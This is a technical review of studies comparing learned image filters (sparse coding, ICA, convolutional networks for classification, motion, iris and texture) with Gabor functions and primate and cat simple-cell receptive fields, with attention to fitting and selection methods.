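In the 1990s, researchers compared learned filters with neurons, setting the pattern for later comparisons with Gabor functions. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many of its neurons are simple cells, which behave largely like linear filters. Each responds to a small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. Light in some parts of this region makes the cell fire faster, and light in neighbouring parts makes it fire more slowly. By the late 1980s, physiologists had mapped these receptive fields in cats and found that Gabor functions fitted them well. Why the cells had such receptive fields was still unexplained, and in 1992 Barlow and Tolhurst asked, "Why do we have edge detectors?" A few years later, two groups trained networks on photographs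 of natural scenes, without labels or a formula for the filters, and obtained Gabor-like shapes.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of patterns,

I(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ·φᵢ(x, y).

The patterns φᵢ, or basis functions, are the same for every patch, while the coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. Training looks for the patterns that give the lowest average value of

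E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ·φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second term penalises the use of coefficients, where σ sets their scale and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Olshausen and Field mostly used S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, S totals 0.69 for a single coefficient of 1 and 0.81 for two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same total energy. The penalty therefore favours describing a patch with a few large coefficients rather than many small ones. Two other choices of S, one of them the absolute value, gave similar results.

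Training alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, the program finds the coefficients that minimise E for each patch. It then changes each pattern by a small multiple of aᵢ times the reconstruction error, averaged over 100 patches. These two steps alone could lower the second term without changing the reconstruction, by doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient. To prevent that, Olshausen and Field kept adjusting the length of each pattern so that all the coefficients had the same variance.

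Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Low frequencies dominate such photographs, so they first amplified each frequency in proportion to its value (whitening) and removed the very highest frequencies, where the pixel grid causes artefacts. They then trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on about 400,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Nearly all the patterns became localised, oriented and band-pass, while a few low-frequency ones covered the whole patch. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, where an octave is a factor of two in frequency, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3. Olshausen and Field called these figures reasonably similar to those for simple cells, which are about 1.5 octaves and 2.

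They also tested the method on artificial images with known components. Training recovered single pixels from sums of a few isolated pixels, gratings from sums of a few gratings, and Gabor functions from sums of a few overlapping Gabor functions. The method therefore doesn't turn every input into Gabor shapes, so the result for photographs must partly reflect the photographs.

Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much variance as possible, failed a similar check. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and noise with the same mixture of frequencies as the photographs produced patterns that looked identical. Some of the patterns looked oriented, but edges in the scenes did not cause this.

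### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, started from the same weighted sum but wanted the coefficients to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Independence is a much stronger requirement than zero correlation. Once coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation of them is also uncorrelated, so infinitely many sets of filters give uncorrelated coefficients. Principal components are one such set, and tiny centre-surround filters, each with a centre one pixel wide, are another. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the rotation that makes the coefficients as independent as possible.

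Bell and Sejnowski passed each coefficient through an S-shaped curve and trained the network to maximise the entropy of the results, that is, to spread them as evenly as possible over their range. With that curve, the method works for coefficients whose distribution has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian. The method therefore assumes the sparsity that Olshausen and Field had made a goal. Bell and Sejnowski thought this was why the two methods gave similar results. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) later placed both methods in one broad class of learning rules.

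ICA distinguishes basis functions from filters, and a cell's receptive field corresponds to a filter. A basis function is a pattern used to build the patch, while a filter is applied to the patch to measure a coefficient. Suppose every two-pixel patch is s₁·(1, 0) + s₂·(1, 1). The second pixel equals s₂, and the first pixel minus the second equals s₁, so the filters are (0, 1) and (1, −1). One filter takes a difference, although neither basis function contains a negative number. In ICA, the filters come from inverting the matrix of basis functions. Sparse coding has no such inverse, so Olshausen and Field measured the receptive fields by presenting single spots of light to the trained network, and found shapes very similar to the basis functions.

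Bell and Sejnowski obtained 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, taken from four photographs of trees and leaves. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. Their outputs were compared by kurtosis, which measures how peaked and long-tailed a distribution is and equals zero for a Gaussian. The average was 10.0, compared with 3.7 for principal components and 4.5 for the centre-surround filters. Random starting weights gave qualitatively the same filters.

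How the images were prepared affected the result. On Bell and Sejnowski's own photographs, the basis functions looked like long edges and extended across the patch. On Olshausen's filtered photographs, the same algorithm produced localised Gabor-like basis functions of several sizes. Filtering the images before training can therefore produce part of the resemblance between a learned code and a set of Gabor functions.

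### Comparing distributions

Both papers relied mainly on pictures and averages. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) made the first detailed comparison with cells in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They applied ICA to 18 × 18 patches from 4,212 calibrated photographs, repeated the analysis on many subsets, and compared histograms of the filters' properties with published measurements from macaque monkeys.

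| Property | Do filters and cells match? |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | Yes |
| Orientation bandwidth | Yes |
| Length | Yes, after rescaling |
| Ratio of length to width | Yes |
| Preferred spatial frequency | No |

"Yes" here means that a statistical test did not detect a difference. The test was lenient, because the filters varied considerably between subsets of photographs and van Hateren and van der Schaaf used that variation as the margin of error. For example, photographs of a waterside landscape with reeds gave a clearly different distribution of orientation bandwidths from photographs of a wood. Comparing lengths also required a free scale factor, because the method does not determine how many degrees of visual angle a pixel represents.

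No rescaling could remove the mismatch in preferred frequency. The cells covered a wide range of frequencies, but almost all the filters were near the finest scale that the pixel grid allows. The grid also affected the filters' orientations. Too many filters were exactly horizontal or vertical, even when van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle before training, so the excess cannot come from the scenes.

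In early runs, about 30% of the filters had no orientation, and van Hateren and van der Schaaf left them out as artefacts of the grid. These filters were only a few pixels across and responded to the highest frequencies. Reducing the number of dimensions from 324 to 240 before training removed them and left the histograms almost unchanged.

### Width and length in wavelengths

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured 70 simple cells in anaesthetised macaques. He showed each cell a random sequence of gratings, calculated the receptive field from the cell's responses, and fitted a Gabor function by least squares. He then described its shape with two numbers,

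nₓ = σₓ·f and n_y = σ_y·f,

where f is the frequency of the stripes, and σₓ and σ_y are the envelope's width across them and its length along them. Both numbers express the size of the envelope in wavelengths, and nₓ is the earlier ripple measure c divided by 2π.

Suppose a cell's stripes repeat every 0.25 degrees of visual angle, so f is 4 cycles per degree, and its envelope has σₓ = 0.1 and σ_y = 0.15 degrees. Then nₓ = 0.4 and n_y = 0.6. These values stay the same if the envelope and stripes both double in size, if the whole pattern is moved or rotated, or if the stripes shift under the envelope. They therefore depend only on shape, and comparing them doesn't require converting pixels to degrees.

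The table shows how nₓ determines the number of visible stripes in an even Gabor function whose weight at the centre is 1.

| nₓ | Weight half a wavelength from centre | Weight one wavelength from centre | Appearance across the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | One blob |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.00 | One blob, very faint flanks |
| 0.4 | −0.46 | 0.04 | Three stripes |
| 0.6 | −0.71 | 0.25 | Five stripes |

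If n_y is also small, the field is a short blob with little or no preferred orientation. A large n_y makes the field long and narrow.

When Ringach plotted n_y against nₓ, the cells lay roughly along a single curve. It ran from near the origin, where there were many blob-like fields, out to fields with several long stripes. He then fitted Gabor functions to the filters from ICA and sparse coding and added them to the plot. The ICA filters formed a tight cluster, so they were nearly copies of one another at different positions, sizes and orientations. The sparse-coding fields were more scattered. Most points from both methods lay to the right of the cells, which means the learned fields had more stripes than the cells' fields. Neither method produced many fields near the origin.

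The ICA filters in this plot came from van Hateren's own group, so closely related filters had passed four of the five earlier comparisons. The choice of measurements may explain part of the difference. Measuring bandwidth in octaves requires a frequency on each side of the peak where the response falls to half. An even Gabor function with nₓ below about 0.26 still passes more than half its peak response at zero frequency, so its bandwidth in octaves is undefined and it can't be included in that histogram. Pictures of learned filters could not reveal the problem either, because nothing in a page of edge detectors shows that blob-shaped filters are missing.

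A Gabor function with a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves at half its peak amplitude has nₓ ≈ 0.39, and one with a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves has nₓ ≈ 0.52. If Olshausen and Field defined bandwidth the same way for cells and basis functions, the small difference between the averages they reported was already a sign that the basis functions had too many stripes.

Ringach noted that the theories' predictions depend on the choice of images, their preparation and the algorithm, and that researchers had hardly explored these effects. He did not conclude that the theories were wrong, and he published his measurements so that others could test new models against them.

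### Changing the sparsity rule and the network

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected the sparsity term. The term that Olshausen and Field used makes coefficients small on average but lets many of them stay slightly above or below zero. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with a fixed charge θ for every unit that is active at all:

E = ½ Σ (pixel error)² + θ · (number of active units).

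If the patterns have unit length, a unit with activity a can lower the first term by at most a²/2, so it is worth using only if a²/2 exceeds θ. Activities between zero and √(2θ) should therefore not occur. At their setting of θ = 0.31, the limit is 0.79, and the histogram of activities had a gap of about that size. Finding the best set of active units is a hard combinatorial problem, which their network solves approximately.

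Rehn and Sommer trained this network and the original sparse-coding model on whitened 16 × 16 patches, giving each three times as many units as input dimensions. They compared 447 fitted fields from the new network and 302 from the original model with those of 146 of Ringach's cells. On the plot of width against length, the new network covered the range of the cells well, from blobs to fields with many stripes. It also produced both symmetric and antisymmetric fields, as the cortex does, but separated the two groups too sharply. The original model produced a narrow range of edge detectors.

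Rehn and Sommer explain the variety by noting that only a few units respond to each patch, so each unit learns from a small, tightly selected set of patches.

They chose θ by trying values across several orders of magnitude and keeping the one whose fields looked most like the monkey data, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. But the original model, with the same number of units and its own best setting, still lacked the blobs, which suggests that the sparsity rule caused the difference. The original model also lacked fields with many stripes in this test, whereas in Ringach's plot its fields had too many. The details of the implementation evidently matter, as Ringach had warned.

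The number of units may also matter. A code is overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, and Olshausen and Field (1997) had already considered such codes for V1 in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that V1 has about 500 times as many neurons as input fibres, a far higher ratio than in any of these models. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) mention that a model with four times as many units as pixels developed a similar variety of shapes under the softer rule, but nobody had compared it with cells quantitatively.

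Another objection to the earlier networks is that the change in each connection depends on the receptive fields of many other units, and a real synapse has no access to that information. Zylberberg and colleagues addressed this with a network of 1,536 units that communicate by spikes and learn by three local rules. Inhibition between two units grows if they fire together more often than independent units would. A unit's threshold rises if it fires more often than a target rate. The weight from a pixel to a unit grows when both are active together, and a correction stops it from growing indefinitely. After training, the network used about 75 spikes on average to represent a patch of 256 pixels.

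In the plot of width against length, the model's fields spanned the whole region that the macaque cells occupied, though a model can do this without producing each shape in the right proportion. The plot shows only 299 of the 1,536 model fields and 116 of 250 recorded cells, because Zylberberg and colleagues left out poor fits and fields centred outside the patch or within one envelope width of its edge. They allowed larger fit errors for the cells, whose measurements contain noise. The edge rule removes large fields more often than small ones, so the plotted fields may not have the same mixture of shapes as the whole network.

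Comparing fields directly avoids the exclusions. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (2013) does this for the same network, using image-alignment techniques that need no Gabor fit.

*On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* (2019), which also applies the network to speech, still describes it as the only known algorithm with spiking units and local rules that learns the diverse shapes found in V1. A more recent spiking model, with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, also learns both blobs and Gabor-like fields. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) reports that 369 of the model's 400 excitatory units (92%) had a Gabor fit error below 10%. Zylberberg and colleagues plotted only 19% of their units, but the two studies used different rules for deciding which fields to keep, so the percentages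 do not show which model is closer to the cortex.

### A count without a fit score

Other researchers have simply counted the filters that look right. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, trained a network neither to reconstruct patches nor to make its outputs sparse. Its filters wₗ had to reproduce a measure of similarity between two patches x and y:

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) ≈ Σₗ ηₗ · exp(−‖x − wₗ‖²/σ²) · exp(−‖y − wₗ‖²/σ²).

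A term on the right is large only when both patches are close to the same filter. Training adjusts the filters and their importance weights ηₗ. Mairal and colleagues trained 256 filters on 300,000 whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels. They normally start training from the centres of clusters of patches, but here they started from random noise so that the filters' structure could not come from their starting values. They judged that 197 of the 256 filters (77%) had interpretable Gabor-like structures and that the rest were less interpretable.

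The count of Gabor-like filters came with no fit error and no rule for what qualifies, so another observer might arrive at a different number. Random 12 × 12 filters would hardly ever look like Gabor functions, so the count is good evidence that training produced localised, oriented patterns. It gives little information about how closely those patterns follow the Gabor formula, and it cannot show whether the filters have the same range of shapes as cells, because a filter with three stripes and one with seven both count as Gabor-like. The less interpretable filters might include blobs, which would make the code more like the cortex while lowering the count.

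### How well Gabor functions describe the cells

Most of these comparisons depend on Gabor fits to the cells, which are also approximations. Ringach found that Gabor functions summarised the receptive fields he measured reasonably well, but he had discarded 37 of his 107 measurements because the eye might have moved or the fit was unstable. He also left out cells whose receptive fields have stripes that drift under the envelope during the response, since these have no fixed phase.

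The measured shape can also depend on the stimulus. Cat cells from an earlier study had slightly smaller values of nₓ than Ringach's macaque cells. That could be a difference between species, but the earlier study used small spots of light. Ringach suggested that spots might make the envelope look too small, because weak responses at its edges don't reach the cell's firing threshold.

Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, used natural photographs as the stimulus instead. They fitted a small convolutional network with a single filter to the responses of each cell in two visual areas of the cat. Gabor functions fitted most of the filters well, but many cells had no preferred orientation, and some of these had centre-surround filters. A Gabor function can't reproduce a complete ring around a centre,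 because its flanks lie on two opposite sides. If the surround is weak, the best fit may be a plain blob that leaves out the ring, which would put the cell near the origin of Ringach's plot.

A larger departure from Gabor functions appears when the stimuli are more complicated than gratings. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) analysed recordings from 1,413 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns, including bars, corners, curves and crosses. They predicted each neuron's responses with small networks whose frozen first layer held Gabor functions in one version and, in another, filters from a convolutional form of sparse coding trained on natural scenes. Some of the learned filters resembled corners, curves and crosses. Both sets covered similar spatial frequencies.

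The learned filters predicted the responses better, especially for neurons that an earlier study had found to be selective for complex patterns. This result is compatible with good Gabor fits to simple cells, because the recordings were not limited to simple cells and most of the test patterns were more complex than bars or gratings. For V1 as a whole, though, a learned code can model the neurons better because it departs from the Gabor formula.

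## First layers of image networks and the Gabor function

Image classifiers learn to name what is in an image, and training changes their filters only to reduce classification errors. Their first layers nevertheless contain fading stripes much like those found by sparse coding and independent component analysis, which learn to describe images. The best-known example is AlexNet, with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest. It has 96 first-layer filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels.

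Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, write that networks trained on real-life images tend to learn "mostly Gabor-like filters" in the first layer. The article *curve detectors* makes the weaker claim that Gabor filters often form there, and describes this as widely agreed. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, see blobs as well as oriented edges and bars among AlexNet's first-layer filters. Both this paper and *GaborNet* rely on a plot of those filters and do not fit a formula to them.

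AlexNet and most of the other networks in this section are now historical. Many current image models are transformers, whose first layer applies its filters to separate patches of the image. In 2025, Lindeberg and colleagues published fits of Gaussian derivatives to the filters of depthwise networks.

### Colour filters

A Gabor function gives one weight per pixel, but an AlexNet filter has three, one for each colour channel. Suppose a filter is a single pattern g(x, y) multiplied by one number each for red, green and blue. With the numbers (1, 1, 1)/3, it applies g to the brightness of the image. With (1, −1, 0), it applies g to the difference between red and green, so its output for a grey photograph is zero. If g is a Gabor function, both filters count as Gabor-like when the researcher compares each channel separately. If the researcher averages the channels first, the second filter becomes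 zero everywhere. The share of filters counted as Gabor-like therefore depends on how the comparison handles colour.

A network's first layer can also learn mostly colour filters. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained a version of AlexNet on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without labels. Their method groups the photographs by the network's outputs, trains the network to predict each photograph's group, and repeats both steps. When the network was trained on colour images, most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. They then removed the colour and increased the local contrast with a fixed transformation based on Sobel filters, which blur in one direction and take differences in the other. The filters learned from these transformed images acted like edge detectors.

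Both cases used the same photographs and training method, so neither these nor any tendency of the architecture towards oriented band-pass filters is enough to produce a layer of edge detectors. The Sobel step is also a fixed difference filter that does some of the edge detection itself, so even a learned blur applied after it would respond to edges in the original photograph.

### The types of unit in InceptionV1

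In 2020, Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image network from Google, into families. They examined each unit's connections to the layers before and after it, and images that strongly activated it. Together, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors made up most of the first layer.

Olah's group called its families ad hoc categories and assigned units to them by judgement, without a fit score. The categories also overlap in shape. For example, a filter that is positive for blue on one side and for yellow on the other detects a change of colour, but it can have the form of an odd Gabor function in each channel.

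InceptionV1's first-layer filters looked messier than those of other networks. Olah's group thought the error signal had probably not reached the early layers very well, because InceptionV1 predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If that is right, how closely a network's filters match Gabor functions depends partly on how well the training worked.

The Gabor-like filters almost always came in pairs with opposite signs. This is useful because a ReLU follows the layer. Suppose a filter's output is cos φ, where φ depends on the position of a stripe under it. The ReLU sets this output to zero for half of all positions. The filter with opposite signs responds at the other half, and the sum of the two rectified outputs is |cos φ|, which is zero at two positions per cycle. Adding a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, gives |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which stays between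 1 and 1.41. Units in InceptionV1's second layer combine several Gabor-like filters of similar orientation in this way. Like complex cells in the visual cortex, they respond to an edge anywhere within a small region, whichever side is darker.

By the third layer, about a quarter of the units responded more strongly to a single long line than to a Gabor pattern, and others responded to small curves and corners. Gabor-like shapes are therefore a feature of the earliest layers, and later layers build other shapes from them.

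*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) presents an automatic method for finding tuning dimensions, which are properties of a stimulus, such as its orientation, that account for much of the variation in a group of units' responses. The method correctly recovered the known dimensions of an artificial bank of Gabor filters before it was applied to the first two layers of InceptionV1. This result doesn't show that InceptionV1's filters are Gabor functions, because a bank of Gaussian derivatives also varies in orientation and size.

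### One round filter followed by 64 small ones

Bertoni and colleagues avoided the problem of colour by converting their CIFAR-10 photographs to greyscale. They also split the early filtering into two steps. First, a single 11 × 11 filter imitates the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and V1. Then, after a ReLU and a normalisation step, 64 filters of size 7 × 7 act on the result.

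The single filter became round and closely matched a Laplacian of a Gaussian (correlation 0.937). This may be largely because the later layers receive only what passes through it and cannot restore what it removes. A filter that took horizontal differences, for example, would give zero for horizontal stripes, so the rest of the network could not distinguish them from a uniform image. A round filter responds equally to all orientations. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, so each can specialise in one orientation.

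The round filter also removed Gaussian-like blobs from the 7 × 7 layer after it. When Bertoni and colleagues trained the same network without the round filter, the 7 × 7 filters included both blobs and Gabor-like stripes. So the layer looked more like a bank of Gabor functions partly because the researchers had added another layer in front of it. The 7 × 7 weights also act on the round filter's output, so they don't describe a filter on the photograph itself.

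Bertoni and colleagues kept only the 48 filters that best matched a Gabor function because they needed a position and an orientation for every filter in the next part of their study. A Gabor fit gives a meaningful orientation only if the filter resembles a Gabor function. They then added learned connections between filters at neighbouring positions and compared them with connections in V1, where cells with similar preferred orientations tend to be linked.

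However, the selection leaves out the strongest evidence against the claim that the layer consists of Gabor functions. The 48 selected filters had a mean correlation of 0.926 with their best fits, so the mean for all 64 could be anywhere from 0.69, if the other 16 had no correlation with theirs, to almost 0.93. If those 16 averaged 0.5, the overall mean would be 0.82. A fair comparison with chance would have to make the same selection, by fitting 64 untrained filters and averaging the best 48.

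The selection also limits what the study can show about orientation and frequency. Among the 48 filters they kept, Bertoni and colleagues found that the preferred orientations covered the full range quite evenly and that most filters had high frequencies. The fits for these filters are good, leaving at most 14% of the variance unexplained on average. Versions of the network with different numbers of layers and filters gave similar results.

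### Fits to responses in a motion network

De Jong and colleagues first fitted moving waves to the deepest layer of FlowNetS's first half. When they extended the fits to the earlier layers, they got a more surprising result about first layers. The error in the table is the sum of squared differences between the unit's responses and the fitted ones, divided by the square of the unit's strongest response.

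| Stage of FlowNetS | Units that responded | Mean normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next to the pixels) | 64 of 64 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 62 of 128 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 234 of 256 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 408 of 512 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 372 of 512 | 1.42 |
| 6 (deepest) | 592 of 1,024 | 1.65 |

The first layer fits worst, although researchers usually expect to find Gabor functions there. De Jong and colleagues conclude that units in the first two stages are not yet as selective for motion as the fitted function, which is a Gabor function in both space and time. A filter could therefore have a Gabor shape in each frame and still fit poorly. The waves were also grey, so a colour-contrast filter would respond only to the extent that its channels failed to cancel out, and what was left need not look like a Gabor function. De Jong and colleagues mention that Ranjan and colleagues plotted the first-layer weights of SpyNet,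 another motion network, and found that they resembled Gabor filters. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the weights and the other concerns responses to motion.

Good fits in the deepest layer were less informative than they seemed, because the ReLU hides part of each response and even an ideal detector of expansion would pass the test for a Gabor filter. De Jong and colleagues therefore also showed the network expanding and rotating waves. About 15% of the active units responded more strongly to expansion than to any wave moving in a straight line, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotation. The second figure may be too high, since the outer parts of a rotating wave move very fast and they did not limit its wavelength in every direction. Even so, for many units the fitted Gabor function describes the response to motion in a straight line but not to the kind of motion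 that activates the unit most.

The bias and the ReLU in the fitted model account for part of its success. FlowNetS receives only two frames, too few to separate temporal frequencies well. A linear filter that weights both frames equally strongly responds at more than half its peak over a range of 0.67 cycles per frame, but the units had a median range of about 0.27. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU, as a negative bias does, narrows the range because only the top of the broad peak stays above zero. If the constant is 80% of the peak, the range falls to 0.29. The sharp tuning in time therefore comes largely from the bias and the ReLU, and the Gabor function alone would not predict it.

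De Jong and colleagues also compared the units with cells in the macaque visual cortex. The units' median spatial-frequency bandwidth was 1.36 octaves, compared with 1.4 for the cells, and their median orientation bandwidth was 52°, compared with 65°. They measured the units' bandwidths from the fitted functions, using only the best-fitting three-quarters of the active units, or about 444 of all 1,024 units. The agreement therefore applies to a selected group, as in Bertoni and colleagues' study.

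### Iris recognition

The standard method for recognising people by their irises, which John Daugman developed, uses Gabor filters. Software unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, applies the filters, and records the sign of the output at certain positions as bits. It then compares two eyes by counting how many bits differ. If Gabor functions are the best filters for this task, a neural network trained to do it should learn them.

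In *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?*, Boyd, Czajka and Bowyer (2020) tested this question with a network that copies OSIRIS, an open-source iris recognition program. OSIRIS has six Gabor kernels, two at each of three sizes: 9 × 15, 9 × 27 and 9 × 51 pixels. It takes 256 values from each kernel's output, giving a 1,536-bit code. Boyd and colleagues made all 1,674 weights of the six kernels trainable and added no layers.

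Each training example consisted of two images of one eye and one image of another. The loss was log(1 + exp(d₁ − d₂)), where d₁ is the distance between the codes of the matching images and d₂ the distance between the codes of different eyes, so it falls when d₁ shrinks or d₂ grows. Boyd and colleagues trained on 80% of a collection of 339,400 images of 3,000 eyes. One run started from random weights and the other from the OSIRIS Gabor kernels.

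Both training runs produced similar kernel shapes. The smallest kernels became edge detectors, the medium-sized ones became blobs, and the largest became simple waves. Boyd and colleagues saw some Gabor properties only in the 9 × 51 kernels. The starting weights cannot explain the result, because training moved the kernels away from Gabor functions even when they started as Gabor functions.

Boyd and colleagues judged the shapes by eye, though. They describe the smallest kernels as looking like flat planes, presumably tilted ones, because a level plane detects no edges. A straight ramp 15 pixels long has a correlation of 0.998 with an odd Gabor function that has a wavelength of 60 pixels and an envelope width of 15. A blob is similarly close to an even Gabor function with few ripples. Some of these kernels might therefore have counted as good matches in a numerical fit with all the parameters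 free, as in Bertoni and colleagues' work.

Comparing the kernels with one another is more informative here. The OSIRIS bank uses the same type of filter at three scales, as a set of Gabor wavelets does, but training produced a different shape at each size. The trained set is therefore organised differently from a Gabor bank, even if each kernel on its own fits a Gabor function.

Boyd and colleagues replaced the original kernels in OSIRIS with the trained ones and tested the program on three collections of images of other people's eyes. The largest test involved 90,000 comparisons between images of the same eye and almost two million between images of different eyes. The original kernels and the two trained sets performed almost identically.

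So Gabor functions are good filters for this task, but other filters are equally good. Boyd and colleagues suggest that a single layer of six kernels may already have reached its highest possible accuracy. The kernels' shapes might also matter very little. Boyd and colleagues could have tested this with untrained random kernels, but they didn't include any in their comparison.

### Retraining classic texture filters

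Starting weights had a more lasting effect in *CNN-Based Refactoring of Hand-Designed Filters for Texture Analysis* by Bianconi, Cusano and colleagues (2019). They initialized the first layer of a texture classifier with one of five banks of 11 × 11 filters, then trained the whole network on grey images of 250 textures. The five banks were Gabor functions, random weights, products of cosines, Zernike polynomials (patterns defined on a disc) and Laws' masks (small kernels for edges, spots and ripples). The Gabor bank had 24 filters, one for each combination of three frequencies, four orientations and two phases.

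During training, simple filters such as edge detectors in the cosine, Zernike and Gabor banks mostly kept their shapes, while complex ones changed more but remained recognisable. The low-pass filters in all the banks became centre-surround filters. Laws' masks began as 5 × 5 kernels surrounded by zeros and spread to the edges of the 11 × 11 window. Some of the random filters became sensitive to edges, and Bianconi and colleagues thought the random bank as a whole resembled the filters of other trained networks.

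The two runs in the iris study ended up with similar filters, but the five banks did not all end up alike, so either no single set of filters is best or training does not always find it. A likely reason for the difference is that only changes to the kernels could reduce the loss in the iris network, while the texture network's later layers could adapt to whatever filters they received. The texture network had eight more trainable layers, and its first layer held only roughly 3,000 of its 1.4 million or so weights. The shapes in a deep network's first layer may therefore partly depend on the filters it had when training began.

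Bianconi and colleagues next removed the filters from the network and tested them on seven other texture collections. They described each image by the mean and standard deviation of each filter's output strength and trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers. The retrained filters were more accurate than the originals in every case. The average gain ranged from 4.9 percentage points for the Zernike polynomials to 8.6 for the random filters.

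Retraining improved the Gabor bank, but this doesn't show that the Gabor formula is a poor choice. Bianconi and colleagues had set the frequencies and widths by hand, and Gabor functions with better parameters might have gained as much. The comparison between banks is more direct evidence against a special role for Gabor functions. Zernike polynomials were the most accurate filters for five of the seven collections, and products of cosines were the most accurate for the other two. The designed banks were generally better than the random one, both before and after training, so starting from designed filters helped even when they weren't Gabor functions.

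### First layers forced to be Gabor functions

A network can also learn the parameters of Gabor functions directly. Gradient descent then adjusts each filter's frequency, orientation, phase and width instead of its individual weights, and the program recalculates the weights from the formula after each change. If filters learned without this restriction differ from Gabor functions only in small details, the restriction should reduce accuracy only slightly.

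Alekseev and Bobe replaced only the first layer and used round envelopes. Pérez and colleagues allowed elongated envelopes and fixed the orientations at equal intervals. They replaced the first layer in most networks and the first three layers in VGG16, a deeper image classifier. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on test images.

| Images | Network | Free filters | Gabor filters |
|---|---|---|---|
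| Dogs and cats | Small network | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Facial expressions | Small network | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| House numbers | WideResNet | 96.62% | 96.70% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet | 99.36% | 99.03% |
| House numbers | VGG16 | 96.52% | 96.18% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.68% | 56.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.03% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 77.68% | 76.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 46.48% | 45.15% |
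| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 67.54% | 64.49% |

The first two rows and the ImageNet row come from Alekseev and Bobe, and the rest from Pérez and colleagues. Neither paper gives the spread over repeated runs for these figures, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The restriction usually lowers accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The only large drop is for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With the same three layers replaced, VGG16 lost much less on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers, so the drop depends on the task as well as on the number of layers.

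The large gain on dogs and cats came from the Gabor network learning more in the same time, not from Gabor functions preventing it from memorising a small set of images. After 90 passes through the data, the Gabor network was right on 79.6% of its training images, and the free network on 73.2%. The free network's accuracy was almost the same on new images, so it had memorised very little.

The Gabor layer also had a better starting point. Alekseev and Bobe set its initial parameters from a standard Gabor bank with five frequencies and eight orientations, whereas free filters usually start from random weights. Training a free layer from the same Gabor bank would separate the benefit of the starting point from that of the formula. Linse and colleagues ran such a control with their edge filters and found almost no difference between keeping the filters fixed and continuing to train them.

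On ImageNet, the Gabor version of AlexNet had only a temporary advantage. It started slowly but led 49.7% to 47.4% after 25 passes through the data. After Alekseev and Bobe reduced the step size, the free version caught up and finished 0.7 points ahead. They suggest that ImageNet contains fewer Gabor-like features than the other collections. Alternatively, free filters may need longer to train but eventually use details that the Gabor formula cannot express, such as different patterns in different colour channels.

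Pérez and colleagues' layer applies every Gabor filter to each input channel separately, passes the results through a ReLU, and mixes them with a 1 × 1 convolution. A single output can therefore combine several orientations and colours. The small losses show that Gabor functions are sufficient building blocks, but not that each free filter in the original network was close to one Gabor function.

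Networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images can also differ in how well they handle altered ones. Pérez and colleagues changed test images by at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, choosing the changes to cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the ordinary VGG16 fell to 23.6% and that of the Gabor version to 30.1%, although the Gabor version had been slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Gabor versions also did better in most of the other tests, with a few exceptions such as AlexNet on CIFAR-100 under the weakest attack. Pérez and colleagues link the improvement to the greatest factor by which a layer can amplify any input pattern. This factor was usually smaller in the Gabor layers, so they passed on less of the changes made to the images.

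## Depthwise image networks and Gaussian derivative filters

Researchers study first-layer filters more often than deeper ones, partly because deeper filters are hard to interpret. Depthwise layers avoid much of this difficulty because each channel has a single two-dimensional kernel, which researchers can compare with a formula at any depth.

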